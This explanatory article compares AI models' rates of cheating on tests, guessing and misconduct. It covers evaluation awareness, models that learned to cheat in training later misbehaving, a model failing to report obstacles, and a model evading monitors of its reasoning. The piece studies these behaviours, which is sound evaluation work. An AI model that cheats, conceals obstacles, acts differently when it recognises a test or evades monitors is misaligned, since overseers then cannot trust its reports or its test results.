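| Gemini 4 Neon | Third in November | 8.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 4.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | First in October | – | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Nine points below Carbon in October | – | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 50.9% | – |
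| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 62.8% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated the least but guessed the most. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed far less often than Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, even though it had led the capability ranking in October. Its weaker predecessor, Argon, guessed even less. Only two of these models have figures for both cheating and guessing, which is too few to tell whether the two are related.

Small differences in the cheating column may not mean much. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between Astra and the two Claude models, but not the gap between Astra and Grok 4.7.

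The guessing rate doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving 118 wrong answers. Another answers 500 correctly and guesses on 30% of the rest, giving 150 wrong answers. The second model has the lower guessing rate, but its users see more false statements. Effort settings also differed, with Astra and Opus run at maximum and Carbon at high.

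OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on Gray Swan's cheating test. Their developers may train harder against cheating, or the models may have less need to cheat because they can finish more of the tasks honestly. Which company made a model can't alone explain the results, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by almost 55 points. But those two models come from different generations and tiers, so comparing them can't show whether capability or training caused the gap.

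The UK's AI Security Institute found a less orderly pattern when it tested models on hacking exercises in July 2026. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences among the three GPT models may be noise. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to capability and that the researchers suspect training and alignment methods are the cause.

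*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning about more serious situations. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But good behaviour on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 43 of the institute's 475 runs, yet Li and colleagues found no misconduct in any of its 80 runs under pressure to meet targets.

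### Understanding a test and recognising one

Capability can affect an alignment score even when a model's underlying tendencies stay the same. A weak agent may look safe because it never gets far enough to misbehave. In Li and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest misconduct rate, at 16.2%, but the third-highest average severity, at 1.68 out of 5. Runs that score 1 or 2 count as safe under the misconduct rate, though these scores cover cases such as careless mistakes and considering misconduct without carrying it out. Even if all of Llama's misconduct received the maximum score, its safe runs must have averaged at least 1.0, compared with at most 0.1 for GPT-5.5. The misconduct rate therefore makes Llama look better than its average severity does.

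A strong agent can understand what the rules are for, notice that a shortcut would break them, and often complete the task without one. This is a real improvement for the user, but it may not hold when honest work can't meet the target, so Li and colleagues designed scenarios where that is the case.

A strong agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it takes for real work. If r is the share of tests it recognises, then

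observed rate = 2%·r + 20%·(1 − r)

A model that recognises 10% of tests has an observed misbehaviour rate of 18.2%. If its successor recognises 70%, the observed rate falls to 7.4%, although both models misbehave equally often in real use. Recognition could also raise the observed rate if a model treats a simulated break-in as a harmless game and takes shortcuts it would otherwise avoid.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Its greater awareness of testing makes the workplace improvement harder to interpret, but doesn't show that the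 improvement is false. The model did worse at reporting obstacles despite this awareness.

Canale recommends varying how realistic a test appears and reporting how much the model's behaviour changes. If misconduct becomes more common as the setting looks more real, the ordinary score is too favourable. Researchers can also check a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If such a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it believed the situation was real.
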